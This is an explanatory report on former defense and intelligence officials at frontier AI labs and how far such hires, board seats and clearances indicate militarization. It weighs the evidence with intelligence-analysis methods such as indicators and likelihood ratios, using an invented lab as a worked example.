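# Personnel ties between frontier AI labs and national security institutions as evidence of militarization

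## The people who move and what militarization means

Personnel ties between frontier AI labs and national security institutions form when, for example, a retired general joins a company's board, an engineer gets clearance to handle military secrets, or an executive becomes a part-time officer in the Army Reserve. Observers often cite these ties as evidence of militarization, meaning roughly that the companies building the most capable AI models are moving into the work of armed forces and spy agencies.

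Personnel ties are easier to see than contracts because companies announce appointments and staff list their careers on LinkedIn, while the terms of military deals mostly stay hidden. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract paperwork, much of it heavily redacted, which the news site The Intercept had to sue the government to get.

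### Labs and security institutions

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The term usually covers OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), used "frontier AI companies" in much this sense when it announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Many firms that sell AI to the military are not frontier labs. Palantir, for example, builds data and targeting software for the armed forces and runs the labs' models inside it.

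On the government side, the largest institution is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It contains the armed services and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and both makes and breaks codes. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is separate from the Pentagon, and a Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies as a group. A deal with one of these bodies does not necessarily cover the others. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reports the department's assurance that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

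The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the civilian body people most easily confuse with these. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it, described it as industry's primary point of contact in the government. People can mistake it for a security body because it works with OpenAI and Anthropic on security risks such as malicious hackers, as NIST reported in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, and because Chris Fall, who became its director in April 2026, had earlier held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research. Fall resigned three months later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The line between civilian and national security bodies may also be shifting. In October 2026 President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge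 of a new federal AI task force, as reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

### Kinds of personnel tie

A personnel tie is a link between a lab and a security institution through a person who serves, has served or holds clearance to work in both. The five main kinds differ a good deal in what the person can do.

In the most familiar kind of move, a former official joins a lab's staff. James Baker ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house think tank, from 2015 to 2025, and in May 2026 became "strategist-in-residence" at Anthropic, as Washington Technology reported in *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was then in the middle of a six-month withdrawal from federal service on Trump's orders.

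Other former officials take seats on governing or advisory bodies, and the powers of these bodies vary widely.

- **Boards.** Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI (2024) also gave him a place on the committee that makes recommendations to the board on critical safety and security decisions.
- **Trusts.** Richard Fontaine, who spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, is a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees select members of the company's board and have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic.
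- **Advisory councils.** ExecutiveBiz lists Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defense, among the members of Anthropic's national security council. Part of the council's job is to help the company find and develop applications in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, as reported in Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. That is closer to product development than to oversight.

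A security clearance ties an employee who stays at the lab to the government. The government decides that the named employee may receive classified information up to a stated level. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon provides for cleared engineers to work alongside the government, with cleared safety researchers also involved.

Part-time commissions go further, because the employee also becomes an officer. In June 2025, the Army made four technology leaders lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. One of them was Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) presented the unit as a way to serve without leaving a company career.

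Finally, company staff take government posts. Cameron Stanley left Amazon Web Services to become Pentagon AI chief in January 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Names Cameron Stanley Next AI Chief*, but Amazon is not among the labs listed above. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, did come from a frontier lab, but his case doesn't meet the definition either, because CAISI, which he was briefly in line to run, is a civilian body. Accounts differ on why he lost the post. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relayed a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that the department had decided to go another way.

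Popular counts of the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the companies that deal with it, usually include a much wider range of people and organizations. In August 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the number of former senior Biden administration staff in the AI industry at over 100. The researchers included people from any executive agency and counted chipmakers, consultancies and venture capital firms as part of the AI industry. The figure is informative about the industry's political connections, but it cannot be used as a count of ties between frontier labs and security institutions.

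### Three meanings of militarization

Much of the disagreement about personnel ties comes from people using "militarization" to mean different things. Here it means growth in at least one of military use, special access and direction.

The plainest form of militarization is military use, in which armed forces or intelligence agencies use a lab's models. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude in national security agencies (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Use can also be fairly shallow. GenAI.mil is a Pentagon website that gives staff access to commercial models, but one official with access told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that users could not build agents or connect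 an inbox. The same official said that at home, with a paid Claude subscription, they could do in 20 minutes work that took four hours on government systems. Models can also arrive long after they are announced. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that Grok would go live on the site that month, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. It arrived with ChatGPT at the end of August (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

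Special access means that security institutions get models, versions or terms that other customers do not, or get them earlier. The clearest public example is Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic restricts to customers in classified environments. According to the company's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), the models refuse less often when a user gives them classified material.

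Direction, where security institutions influence what a lab builds, studies, publishes or releases, is the hardest of the three to observe. Almost any large customer has some mild influence of this kind. Anthropic, for example, built Claude Gov using feedback from government users. Influence over a lab's general models or its research would be more serious. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported from the contract records that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. But the request is evidence only of what the Pentagon wanted, and OpenAI wrote in its account of the 2026 agreement that it would not remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

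The strongest recent evidence that the government directs the labs' work concerns cryptography. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the Trump administration asked labs to pause work on the mathematics behind encryption after they told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress. It is unclear whether all of them paused. He also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, an arrangement he likened to "a secret regulatory regime". The article does not name its sources for this. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged "close consultation on what to disclose and when". The two companies withheld their methods and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have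 thus confirmed government influence on publication, but the claims about research and release rest on one journalist's reporting.

A lab can have any one of the three without the others. Take an invented lab called Marram.

- **Military use alone:** an army supply depot buys ordinary Marram subscriptions, the same ones a law firm would buy, and uses them to draft inventory reports.
- **Special access alone:** Marram signs a contract that gives an intelligence agency each new model two months early, but the agency's secure network fails its inspection and nobody ever logs in.
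- **Direction alone:** a defense ministry that uses none of Marram's models persuades the company to withhold a paper on code-breaking.

Anthropic's actual position in late 2026 is close to the last of these. The Pentagon has been removing Claude from its classified systems, while the government and the company consult closely about what Anthropic should disclose.

Militarization is distinct from lobbying, ordinary government purchasing, civilian safety regulation and nationalization. Lobbying is a company's attempt to influence government, whereas direction means that a security institution tells the company what to do. Ordinary government purchasing supplies models to bodies such as tax offices on standard terms, and it becomes military use only when the buyer is an armed force or an intelligence agency. Civilian safety regulation can delay or block a model as firmly as direction can, but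 a civilian body holds the authority. Nationalization means that the state takes over a company or its assets, which no form of militarization requires.

### From 2024 to late 2026

In January 2024 OpenAI deleted an explicit ban on military uses from its usage policy, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Nakasone joined its board that June. The pace picked up in 2025: Anthropic announced Claude Gov on June 6, the Army swore in the first officers of Detachment 201 a week later, the Pentagon awarded its four frontier AI contracts in July, and GenAI.mil opened in December with a version of Gemini. In February 2026 talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down because the company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached its agreement for classified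 work on February 27. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts a supplier's use in defense work, on two legal grounds. A federal judge found one designation unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). By then about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work on Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers, as its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that month. The dealings over cryptography, which had gone on privately since the summer, became public in early December.

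Hires and appointments occurred throughout this period, but it is hard to tell whether they caused what followed or were early signs of it. In October 2024, when OpenAI had just hired a security executive from Palantir, Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) acknowledged that the move alone might be only a new hire, but placed it alongside the company's other steps toward defense work. Nakasone's appointment is no easier to interpret. He is a former head of the NSA, and he had been on OpenAI's board for more than a year and a half when the company signed a Pentagon agreement that left out the NSA. Which ties should change an observer's estimates of military use, of special access or of direction, and by how much?

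## What a personnel tie could tell an observer

An observer who sees a retired general join a lab is trying to infer something hidden, such as a contract or a private promise. Intelligence analysts had the same problem when they watched foreign armies for signs of attack. From about 1948, US agencies listed steps that the Soviet Union might take before a war, such as calling up reservists. They called each expected step an indicator and called news that it had happened an indication. More generally, an indicator is an observable fact that people watch for because it should be more common when a hidden development is under way.

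One advantage of troop movements over hires as indicators is that they are expensive. States rarely pay to move and supply a large force unless they expect to use it, so a buildup rules out many innocent motives. A retired official's salary is trivial to a large AI company, which could have many reasons for paying it.

### Likelihood ratios

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles for CIA analysts, calls evidence "diagnostic" when it changes the relative likelihood of competing explanations. He gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because so many illnesses cause fever. Analysts tend to pick a favorite explanation and gather facts that fit it, often without noticing that the same facts fit the alternatives just as well.

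The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gave the example of foreign troops deploying to a border. If the deployment is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2. The analyst then multiplies:

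revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate where it was, however striking the observation.

The next two examples use Marram, the invented lab from the previous section, and made-up percentages. Suppose an observer starts out 30% confident that Marram gives a security institution special access, and that 90% of labs with special access employ a former security official, as do 70% of labs without it. The observer then learns that Marram employs one. The likelihood ratio is 90/70, or about 1.3, so the observer's confidence should rise to about 36%. Among 1,000 imaginary labs, 300 have special access and 270 of those employ a former official, as do 490 of the other 700. So 270 of the 760 labs with a former official, or about 36%, have special access.

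Suppose the observer learns instead that Marram is recruiting engineers to maintain a separate version of its model on a classified network. If 60% of labs with special access do this, against 5% of labs without it, the ratio is 12, and the estimate rises from 30% to about 84%. Labs with special access are less likely to advertise such jobs than to employ a former official, but the advertisements are much better evidence because other labs rarely post them.

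The absence of a common tie can be more informative than its presence. If Marram employed no former security officials, the estimated probability that it has special access would fall from 30% to 12.5%, because only 10% of labs with special access employ none, compared with 30% of other labs. This inference holds only if the observer would have seen such a tie if it existed. Heuer advises analysts who are about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether they could realistically expect to see any. An observer could expect to see a board member's tie, but often not that of an engineer with a clearance.

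One objection is that nobody knows the real percentages. There are only about five frontier labs, so an observer cannot count how many of those without special access employ former officials, and has to guess from similar technology companies. Professionals disagree even about much more dramatic signals, and *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes military officers with strong and conflicting views on what would be a clear sign of impending war. Zlotnick reports the reply that analysts disagree just as much when they avoid numbers, only less openly. That reply is fair here because rough numbers are enough, since the observer only needs to know whether the ratio for a former official is closer to 1 or to 10. Changing the ratio from 1.2 to 1.4 raises the estimate only from 34% to 37.5%.

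### Five tests for an indicator

Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a training presentation for analysts, defines an indicator as a set of facts that would be very unlikely to occur together without the thing in question. This is a stricter test than "more common if true". It also lists five criteria for a good indicator, which should be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Personnel ties do well on some of these and badly on others.

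They are mostly **observable**, which is why people use them, although clearances and informal advice are much harder to see than appointments.

An indicator is **valid** if it bears on the specific question the observer is asking. A former Pentagon purchasing official in a lab's sales department is some evidence of military use, but almost no evidence that national security institutions direct the lab. Much commentary on the revolving door mistakenly infers control from a tie that is relevant to sales.

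An indicator is **reliable** if two people who look for it separately will find the same thing. "Ties to the national security establishment" is not reliable. For example, a researcher who used narrower definitions than the Revolving Door Project's would have counted fewer former Biden officials. "Former employees of the Pentagon or an intelligence agency now on the staff of a named lab" comes much closer to being reliable.

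A **stable** indicator means the same thing from year to year. A hire from the Pentagon would have been surprising at OpenAI in 2023, when the company's policy still banned military uses, but was routine by late 2026. Old observations also lose value. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick points out that even an analyst who believed them could not treat this as a permanent commitment, because governments change their minds. Similarly, Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, which is better evidence of the company's plans that summer than of its plans now.

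Personnel ties do worst at being **unique**, which means pointing to only one development. To test for this, Pherson Associates teaches analysts to list the possible scenarios across the top of a table and the candidate indicators down the side, rate how likely each indicator is to appear in each scenario, and discard those rarely rated unlikely. For example, a lab might sell ordinary subscriptions to the government, give an agency special access, or take direction from it. An analyst comparing these three scenarios would discard "employs a former security official" because it is likely in all of them, but keep "puts a serving intelligence officer on the committee that approves research papers" because it is very unlikely in the first two.

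### How a tie could matter

The most direct link between personnel ties and militarization is preparation for classified work. A lab that decides to seek such work, or signs a contract for it, needs people with clearances, because other staff may not see the data or enter the rooms where the systems run. It recruits people who already have clearances or asks the government to clear its own employees. These people install and test the model on the agency's network before the agency can use it. Ties of this kind are therefore evidence about special access and military use, and they should appear before both.

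It is hard to predict how long before an action its warning signs will appear. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for more than three months. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet Union made all its preparations in a few days. US agencies eventually stopped sorting most of their indicators into long-range and short-range ones. An observer of AI labs should likewise be wary of concluding that a hire meant nothing because no contract followed within a year.

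People also bring know-how. A former intelligence officer can show a product team how analysts write their reports, which systems they have to copy data between and what makes them distrust a tool. The team changes the product, analysts find it more useful and military use grows. If the changes go into a version that only agencies can buy, special access grows too. The hire usually comes before the growth in use, although a lab may also look for such a person after its first contract disappoints the customer. The person's job matters because a former officer who works with engineers every day can pass on far more of this knowledge than one who gives speeches.

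Personnel ties can reflect influence over purchasing whether they form before or after a contract. A former official who has joined a lab may call old colleagues, learn what they want to buy and persuade them to write requirements that the lab can meet. Lab employees who take government posts can also steer purchases from the inside. An official who is still in government may favor a lab in the hope of a job there, and an observer who checks only for hires made before the contract will miss an official hired afterward. Such influence is relevant mainly to military use, and to special access if the official agrees to unusual terms.

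People who worry about direction usually fear influence over the lab itself. They fear that someone close to a security institution will take a position with a say over research, publication or release, learn of unreleased work, recognize that the institution would care about it, and argue for changing it or holding it back. Colleagues may defer to that person, partly because they cannot check claims that rest on secret information. If this happened, the tie should predate the change, and the person should have had real authority or at least a regular place in the discussion. But an institution can influence a lab without any such person, as the reported request to pause cryptography research suggests. Former officials also don't always want what their old employers want.

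A tie of this kind could cause militarization instead of being a symptom of it, which makes the likelihood ratio tricky to apply. Zlotnick's example is President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against placing Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy presumably hoped to deter the shipment, which would make missiles less likely. An analyst applying the ratio mechanically might instead raise the estimate that missiles were coming, because Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if they were. Zlotnick's solution is to imagine even odds before the event and judge directly what the odds should be after it. For a new board member, the observer could start from even odds that the lab would withhold a paper at the NSA's request, then judge what the odds would be with this person on the board.

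A tie can also serve as a public signal of allegiance. A lab that officials distrust appoints someone they respect and announces the appointment widely. Officials and members of Congress conclude that the company is on their side, and they become more willing to buy from it or share information with it. The signal provides only indirect evidence about military use and special access, and little evidence about direction. The appointment should come before the improvement in relations that it is meant to produce, so it may follow a quarrel, when military use is falling.

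### Other explanations for the same ties

Labs would hire some former security officials for other reasons even if none of these mechanisms were at work. Those reasons determine how common personnel ties are among labs without special access or direction.

The most ordinary reason for such a hire is sales. Government purchasing is slow and full of special rules, so companies that want government customers hire people who know those rules. Sales is an alternative explanation to special access or direction, but not always to military use, because an ordinary sale to the army is military use. To tell the difference, an observer can look at which customers the new employee handles and on what terms they buy.

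Labs also lobby on export controls for chips, state AI laws and permits for data centers. Former national security officials are useful for this because lawmakers often discuss AI as a contest with China. If a lab hired someone to lobby, that person will probably have a policy title, spend time with congressional staff and have little contact with engineers. Labs hire some other people to stop foreign spies from stealing their models.

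A company may also hire from national security institutions as a political hedge. If it fears hostile treatment, it hires people with friends in power, and perhaps some from the other party in case power changes hands. Anthropic hired James Baker from the Pentagon's think tank in the middle of the company's withdrawal from federal service. An attempt to repair relations or understand its opponent explains that hire at least as well as growing military use does. Hires made for this reason should follow elections and disputes more closely than contracts.

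Finally, a wave of hires may reflect the number of officials looking for work rather than a change in the labs' plans. A change of administration puts thousands of political appointees out of work at about the same time, and AI companies are growing and pay well. Comparing AI with other industries would test this explanation. If banks and consultancies hired former security officials at the same rate in the same months, the supply of officials is a better explanation than anything particular to AI.

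A lab can have several of these motives for a single hire. It may take on a retired general to protect it from spies, reassure Congress and gain access to Pentagon officials. An innocent motive is therefore compatible with militarization, but finding one makes the tie less surprising if the lab is not militarizing, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

### Ten hires from one recruiting drive

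Suppose Marram hires ten former officials in one month. An observer might treat each hire as separate evidence with the 90/70 ratio from the earlier example. Multiplying ten such ratios gives about 12, which raises the estimated probability that Marram gives special access from 30% to 84%. The ten weak indicators would then count for as much as the job advertisements for the classified network.

This is valid only if the hires are independent, meaning that once the observer assumes either that Marram gives special access or that it doesn't, one hire doesn't make another more likely. Hires from a single recruiting drive aren't independent. If one executive got a budget for a government sales team and filled ten positions, all ten hires result from one decision. After the first few, the rest would have followed with or without special access, so their ratios are close to 1 and the estimate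 should stay near 36%. The size of the drive may itself be informative, but then the observer should estimate how much more common drives of that size are among labs with special access, and multiply by that ratio once.

Evidence can weaken in a similar way as events unfold. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops toward the border. The threats had already convinced analysts that the large country would at least apply heavy pressure. Troops at the border fit heavy pressure almost as well as invasion, so the ratio was about 1, even though in hindsight the troops look like strong evidence of the coming invasion. Likewise, once a lab has publicly opened a government sales business, appointing one more retired general adds very little to the case for special access, although the same appointment two years earlier might have added a good deal.

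News coverage also produces evidence that isn't independent. Twenty articles about one appointment are evidence of only one appointment, and Heuer warns that reports may agree only because they repeat the same information.

### Publicity and concealment

Publicly known ties are a biased sample. Reporters write about generals and former agency heads, and seldom about mid-level engineers with security clearances who may matter more to classified work. They also look hardest at companies they already suspect of military ambitions. A lab may therefore have many known ties because it has received a lot of attention.

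An observer can easily see a connection between personnel ties and military deals where none exists. Heuer describes an experiment in which nurses judged from 100 patient cards whether a symptom was related to a disease. If 25 cards show both, the nurses still can't tell whether the two are related without knowing how many patients had only the symptom, only the disease, or neither. Press coverage of AI labs mostly supplies cases with both a tie and a military deal. To judge whether ties go with deals, an observer also needs companies that hired former officials and got no deal, companies that got deals without such hires, and companies with neither.

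Labs can also hide their ties or exaggerate them. "Targets learn your indicators and adapt," as Pherson Associates put it. A lab worried about staff protests could use former officials as outside consultants, leave them off its website and have a contractor employ the engineers with security clearances. A lab that wants to look patriotic could announce a board of retired admirals who have no real duties. This makes the number of visible ties weaker evidence of how militarized a lab is, whether there are none or many.

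Observers can protect themselves somewhat by giving more weight to facts that are hard to fake or hide, such as a separate model for classified networks. They can also write down in advance which events would change their minds, as Heuer recommends, because events are easy to explain away once they have happened. For Marram, an observer might write that another retired general on the advisory council would not change the estimate, but that job advertisements for engineers to run a classified version of the model would raise it above 80%.

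## Former officials on lab payrolls, boards and advisory councils

Two organizations published detailed counts of former officials at AI companies in 2026. The Revolving Door Project, a US watchdog group, tracks people from the Biden administration across the AI industry, and The Lever, an investigative news site, examined OpenAI's hires. Both counts are useful as lists of names, but they include many people whose old or new jobs have little to do with the military. Anyone using them as evidence of militarization has to check each person's old and new jobs.

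### The tracker of former Biden officials

Researchers at the Revolving Door Project searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under President Biden and had since joined the staff or board of an AI company. They judged each person's seniority from titles and duties, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. By August 2026 they had over 100 names. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), a newsletter about the results, lists 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir. These four companies account for 48 people, so more than half of those on the list work elsewhere in the industry.

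The design suits the group's goal, which is for a future Democratic administration to keep people from AI companies out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. A former Treasury official is therefore as relevant as a former Pentagon official, and people who served only under Republicans are barely relevant.

The tracker covers only one administration, which is a serious gap for an observer of militarization. *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), by the Chinese news agency 财联社, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also recruited from the Trump administration, and that Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump officials that year, one of them to its board. The tracker omits them, so a lab that switched from hiring Democrats to hiring Republicans would seem to have stopped hiring officials.

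The tracker also doesn't count the senior Biden officials who went to banks, law firms, universities and other employers outside AI, so it can't show whether the 22 people it lists are a large or small share of those who changed jobs. The Revolving Door Project acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out officials who had planned to stay, but argues that choosing an AI company is still revealing because the private sector offers plenty of other jobs. That would be a good argument if AI companies had hired an unusually large share of the people leaving, but without the missing count there is no way to tell. The tracker is also a snapshot from one month, so it can't show whether hiring is speeding up.

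Palantir's ranking is the clearest sign that the totals do not measure military work. The newsletter describes Palantir as a contractor with "mega contracts" at the Defense Department and several other agencies, yet it employs a third as many former Biden officials as Meta. Meta's nine all came from the State Department or the White House, and one of them manages a child safety project. Palantir has sold software to the government for about two decades, so it may have hired its government specialists long before Biden's officials left, or it may recruit people too junior for the tracker to include. The largest traditional defense contractors employ far more former Pentagon officials than any lab does.

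### The Lever's count of OpenAI hires

The second count comes from *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* (Burke, 2026), which The Lever published on April 1. Burke reported that OpenAI had hired "over a dozen" government insiders with national security experience since early 2024. Other outlets reprinted the investigation, including Jacobin under the title *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?*, so the figure there is the same count.

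Unlike the Revolving Door Project, Burke included Republicans and congressional staff, and he gave dates for many of the hires. His article describes 14 people who joined OpenAI as employees, advisers or directors. Nine of them had worked at the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. The other five are two former aides to Senator Lindsey Graham, a former senator, a former spokesperson for the National Security Council and a former national security adviser at the Justice Department.

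Considering the new jobs reduces the number further. Two of the nine, Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, held Pentagon posts earlier in their careers but came to OpenAI from the Commerce Department's program to subsidize chip factories. Burke says the company hired them to support data centers and infrastructure. That leaves seven, including Paul Nakasone, who sits on the board and is not an employee. Burke ties the jobs of only two of the seven, Katrina Mulligan and Joseph Larson, to particular agreements or dealings with the Pentagon.

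Burke's dates also make the hires look more like a cause of OpenAI's military business than they may have been. Larson, a former deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, became OpenAI's head of government in July 2025, a month after OpenAI won its $200 million Pentagon contract, so his work at the company cannot explain the contract. Burke also dates OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, a maker of military drones and software, to June 2025, but Anduril announced it in December 2024, as Lovelace (2025) reported in The Washington Times. That was seven months before Larson, a former Anduril executive, joined OpenAI.

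Larson may have mattered more later. Burke reports that the Pentagon contacted him in early 2026, when its talks with Anthropic were failing, and that he led the work on the deal that followed. As a former official whom Pentagon staff already knew, he could well have sped up that deal. But the department needed another supplier, and it would probably have called OpenAI no matter who ran government sales there.

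### Counting only defense and intelligence posts

A similar recount of the tracker must be partial, because the newsletter names only 13 of the 48 people at the four companies. The table counts those who, according to the newsletter or Burke, have ever held a post in the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. The last column also counts people who worked for the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president.

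| Company | Former Biden officials in the tracker | Named in the newsletter | Named, with a Pentagon or intelligence post | Same, adding National Security Council staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 14 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Meta | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Palantir | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The result for Anthropic depends entirely on whether researchers count the National Security Council as part of the national security establishment. Three of the four people the newsletter names at Anthropic, Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee, were on the council's staff under Biden. The fourth, Joel Meyer, came from the Department of Homeland Security but had also been a director at the council, according to *Joel Meyer*, a biography published by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The council does not buy AI models or command troops, but its staff work with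 the agencies that do. Careful researchers could therefore count all four people or none.

The zero in Anthropic's row also covers only the hires the newsletter names. The newsletter reports that the company's 14 hires include people from the Defense Department but doesn't name them. It presumably named people who illustrated its argument, so the 13 are a poor sample of the 48. Meta is the only company for which the newsletter settles the question. If all nine of its hires came from the State Department or the White House, none came to Meta from the Pentagon or an intelligence agency.

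Neither count includes a figure for Google DeepMind or xAI. The Revolving Door Project treats Google and xAI (which it lists as SpaceXAI) as part of the industry. Burke mentions that Connie LaRossa, one of OpenAI's hires, had previously worked on Google's national security team, but neither source gives that team's size or its other members' backgrounds. A ranking of labs by their known former officials would therefore leave out two of the four labs that won Pentagon contracts in 2025.

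### What the former officials do

Of the jobs former officials take at labs, selling to the government is the most directly connected to military use. Katrina Mulligan spent more than 15 years in the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*. She was chief of staff to the Secretary of the Army, and before that the second-ranking official in the office that oversees special operations. She now leads national security work for OpenAI for Government, the company's public-sector business. According to Burke, she structures agreements there with the Pentagon and other national security customers. These agreements determine which agencies can use the models, and may also create special access if they include terms that other customers do not get.

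OpenAI hired Mulligan in February 2024, one month after it deleted its ban on military uses and well over a year before the first large Pentagon contract. Her appointment was quite good evidence at the time that the company meant to seek military customers, since it would otherwise have had little use for someone to negotiate with them.

A count of former officials can overstate the military ties of some sales staff and miss those of others. Joel Meyer's background in homeland security and at the White House could make him look like a military salesman, but he heads Anthropic's business with federal civilian agencies. Anthropic hired Steve Sloss from Palantir. According to Poulson, a journalist who writes about surveillance and defense contracts, Sloss became the company's main contact for pitching to US intelligence agencies, including for military targeting. A count could easily miss him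 because Poulson describes his previous employer as a company, although his job bears more directly on military use than most of the jobs in the tracker.

Policy staff have a less direct effect. Sasha Baker held posts in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council, and Fortune (2026) identifies her as OpenAI's head of national security policy. Chhabra, who worked on technology at the council, took a similar post at Anthropic. People in these jobs explain the company's position to officials and lawmakers, and advise their own executives on how the government is likely to react. They don't supply models to the armed forces, but they may influence the rules on how military customers can use them, and could make those rules stricter or looser. Anthropic employed several National Security Council veterans when it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

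James Baker does strategy research at Anthropic, where he leads analysis of how AI is affecting American institutions and competition with China. He told Washington Technology that people were not thinking enough about AI systems that improve themselves, and that the greatest risk was to "the long-term viability of present institutions in war and in peace". The Pentagon might learn something from his conclusions, as might anyone else who reads them, but his job does not provide the Pentagon with a model or give it a say in what Anthropic builds.

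A former official could most easily affect what a lab studies by working in technical research. Neither Burke nor the Revolving Door Project's newsletter describes anyone in such a job. This is only slight evidence that no such people exist, because both focus on political appointees and senior officials. A mathematician who left the NSA for a research team would probably not have held a prominent title and might keep their biography deliberately vague.

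### Directors, trustees and advisers

Directors, trustees and advisers have very different powers, though their titles can sound equally important in a press release. A company's board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who runs the company. An individual director is entitled to join the board's discussions and vote, but cannot sign a contract or order a model's release alone.

When OpenAI (2024) announced Nakasone's appointment, it emphasized protecting its training computers and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. It also expected him to help the company understand how AI could detect and respond to cyberattacks. His place on the Safety and Security Committee may matter more than his vote on the board. In June 2024 the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. That September OpenAI announced that the committee,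 with Nakasone as one of its four members, would oversee model launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

His seat therefore fits the worry about direction better than that of any other former official named here. He ran the NSA until early 2024, he hears about important models before the public does, and he has belonged to a body with the power to hold them back. But the seat shows only that he could pass on the NSA's concerns or argue for them. OpenAI would have good reasons to put a cybersecurity expert on such a committee even if it had no dealings with the NSA.

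Lovelace calls Nakasone "a facilitator for collaboration between the spies and AI makers". Poulson points out that OpenAI won a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyber warfare organization, after appointing Nakasone, who used to lead the command. Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had taken steps to deal with any conflict of interest, and received no answer. The timing justifies the question, but it is poor evidence that Nakasone influenced the award, since Cyber Command is an obvious customer for a company whose models can find and fix weaknesses in software.

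Richard Fontaine's seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the company's daily decisions. The Trust owns a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. It can now choose four of the seven, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic says the trustees also advise the company on critical decisions and are paid only for their time and service. When Anthropic first described the arrangement in detail, it said it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, which presumably includes most government sales.

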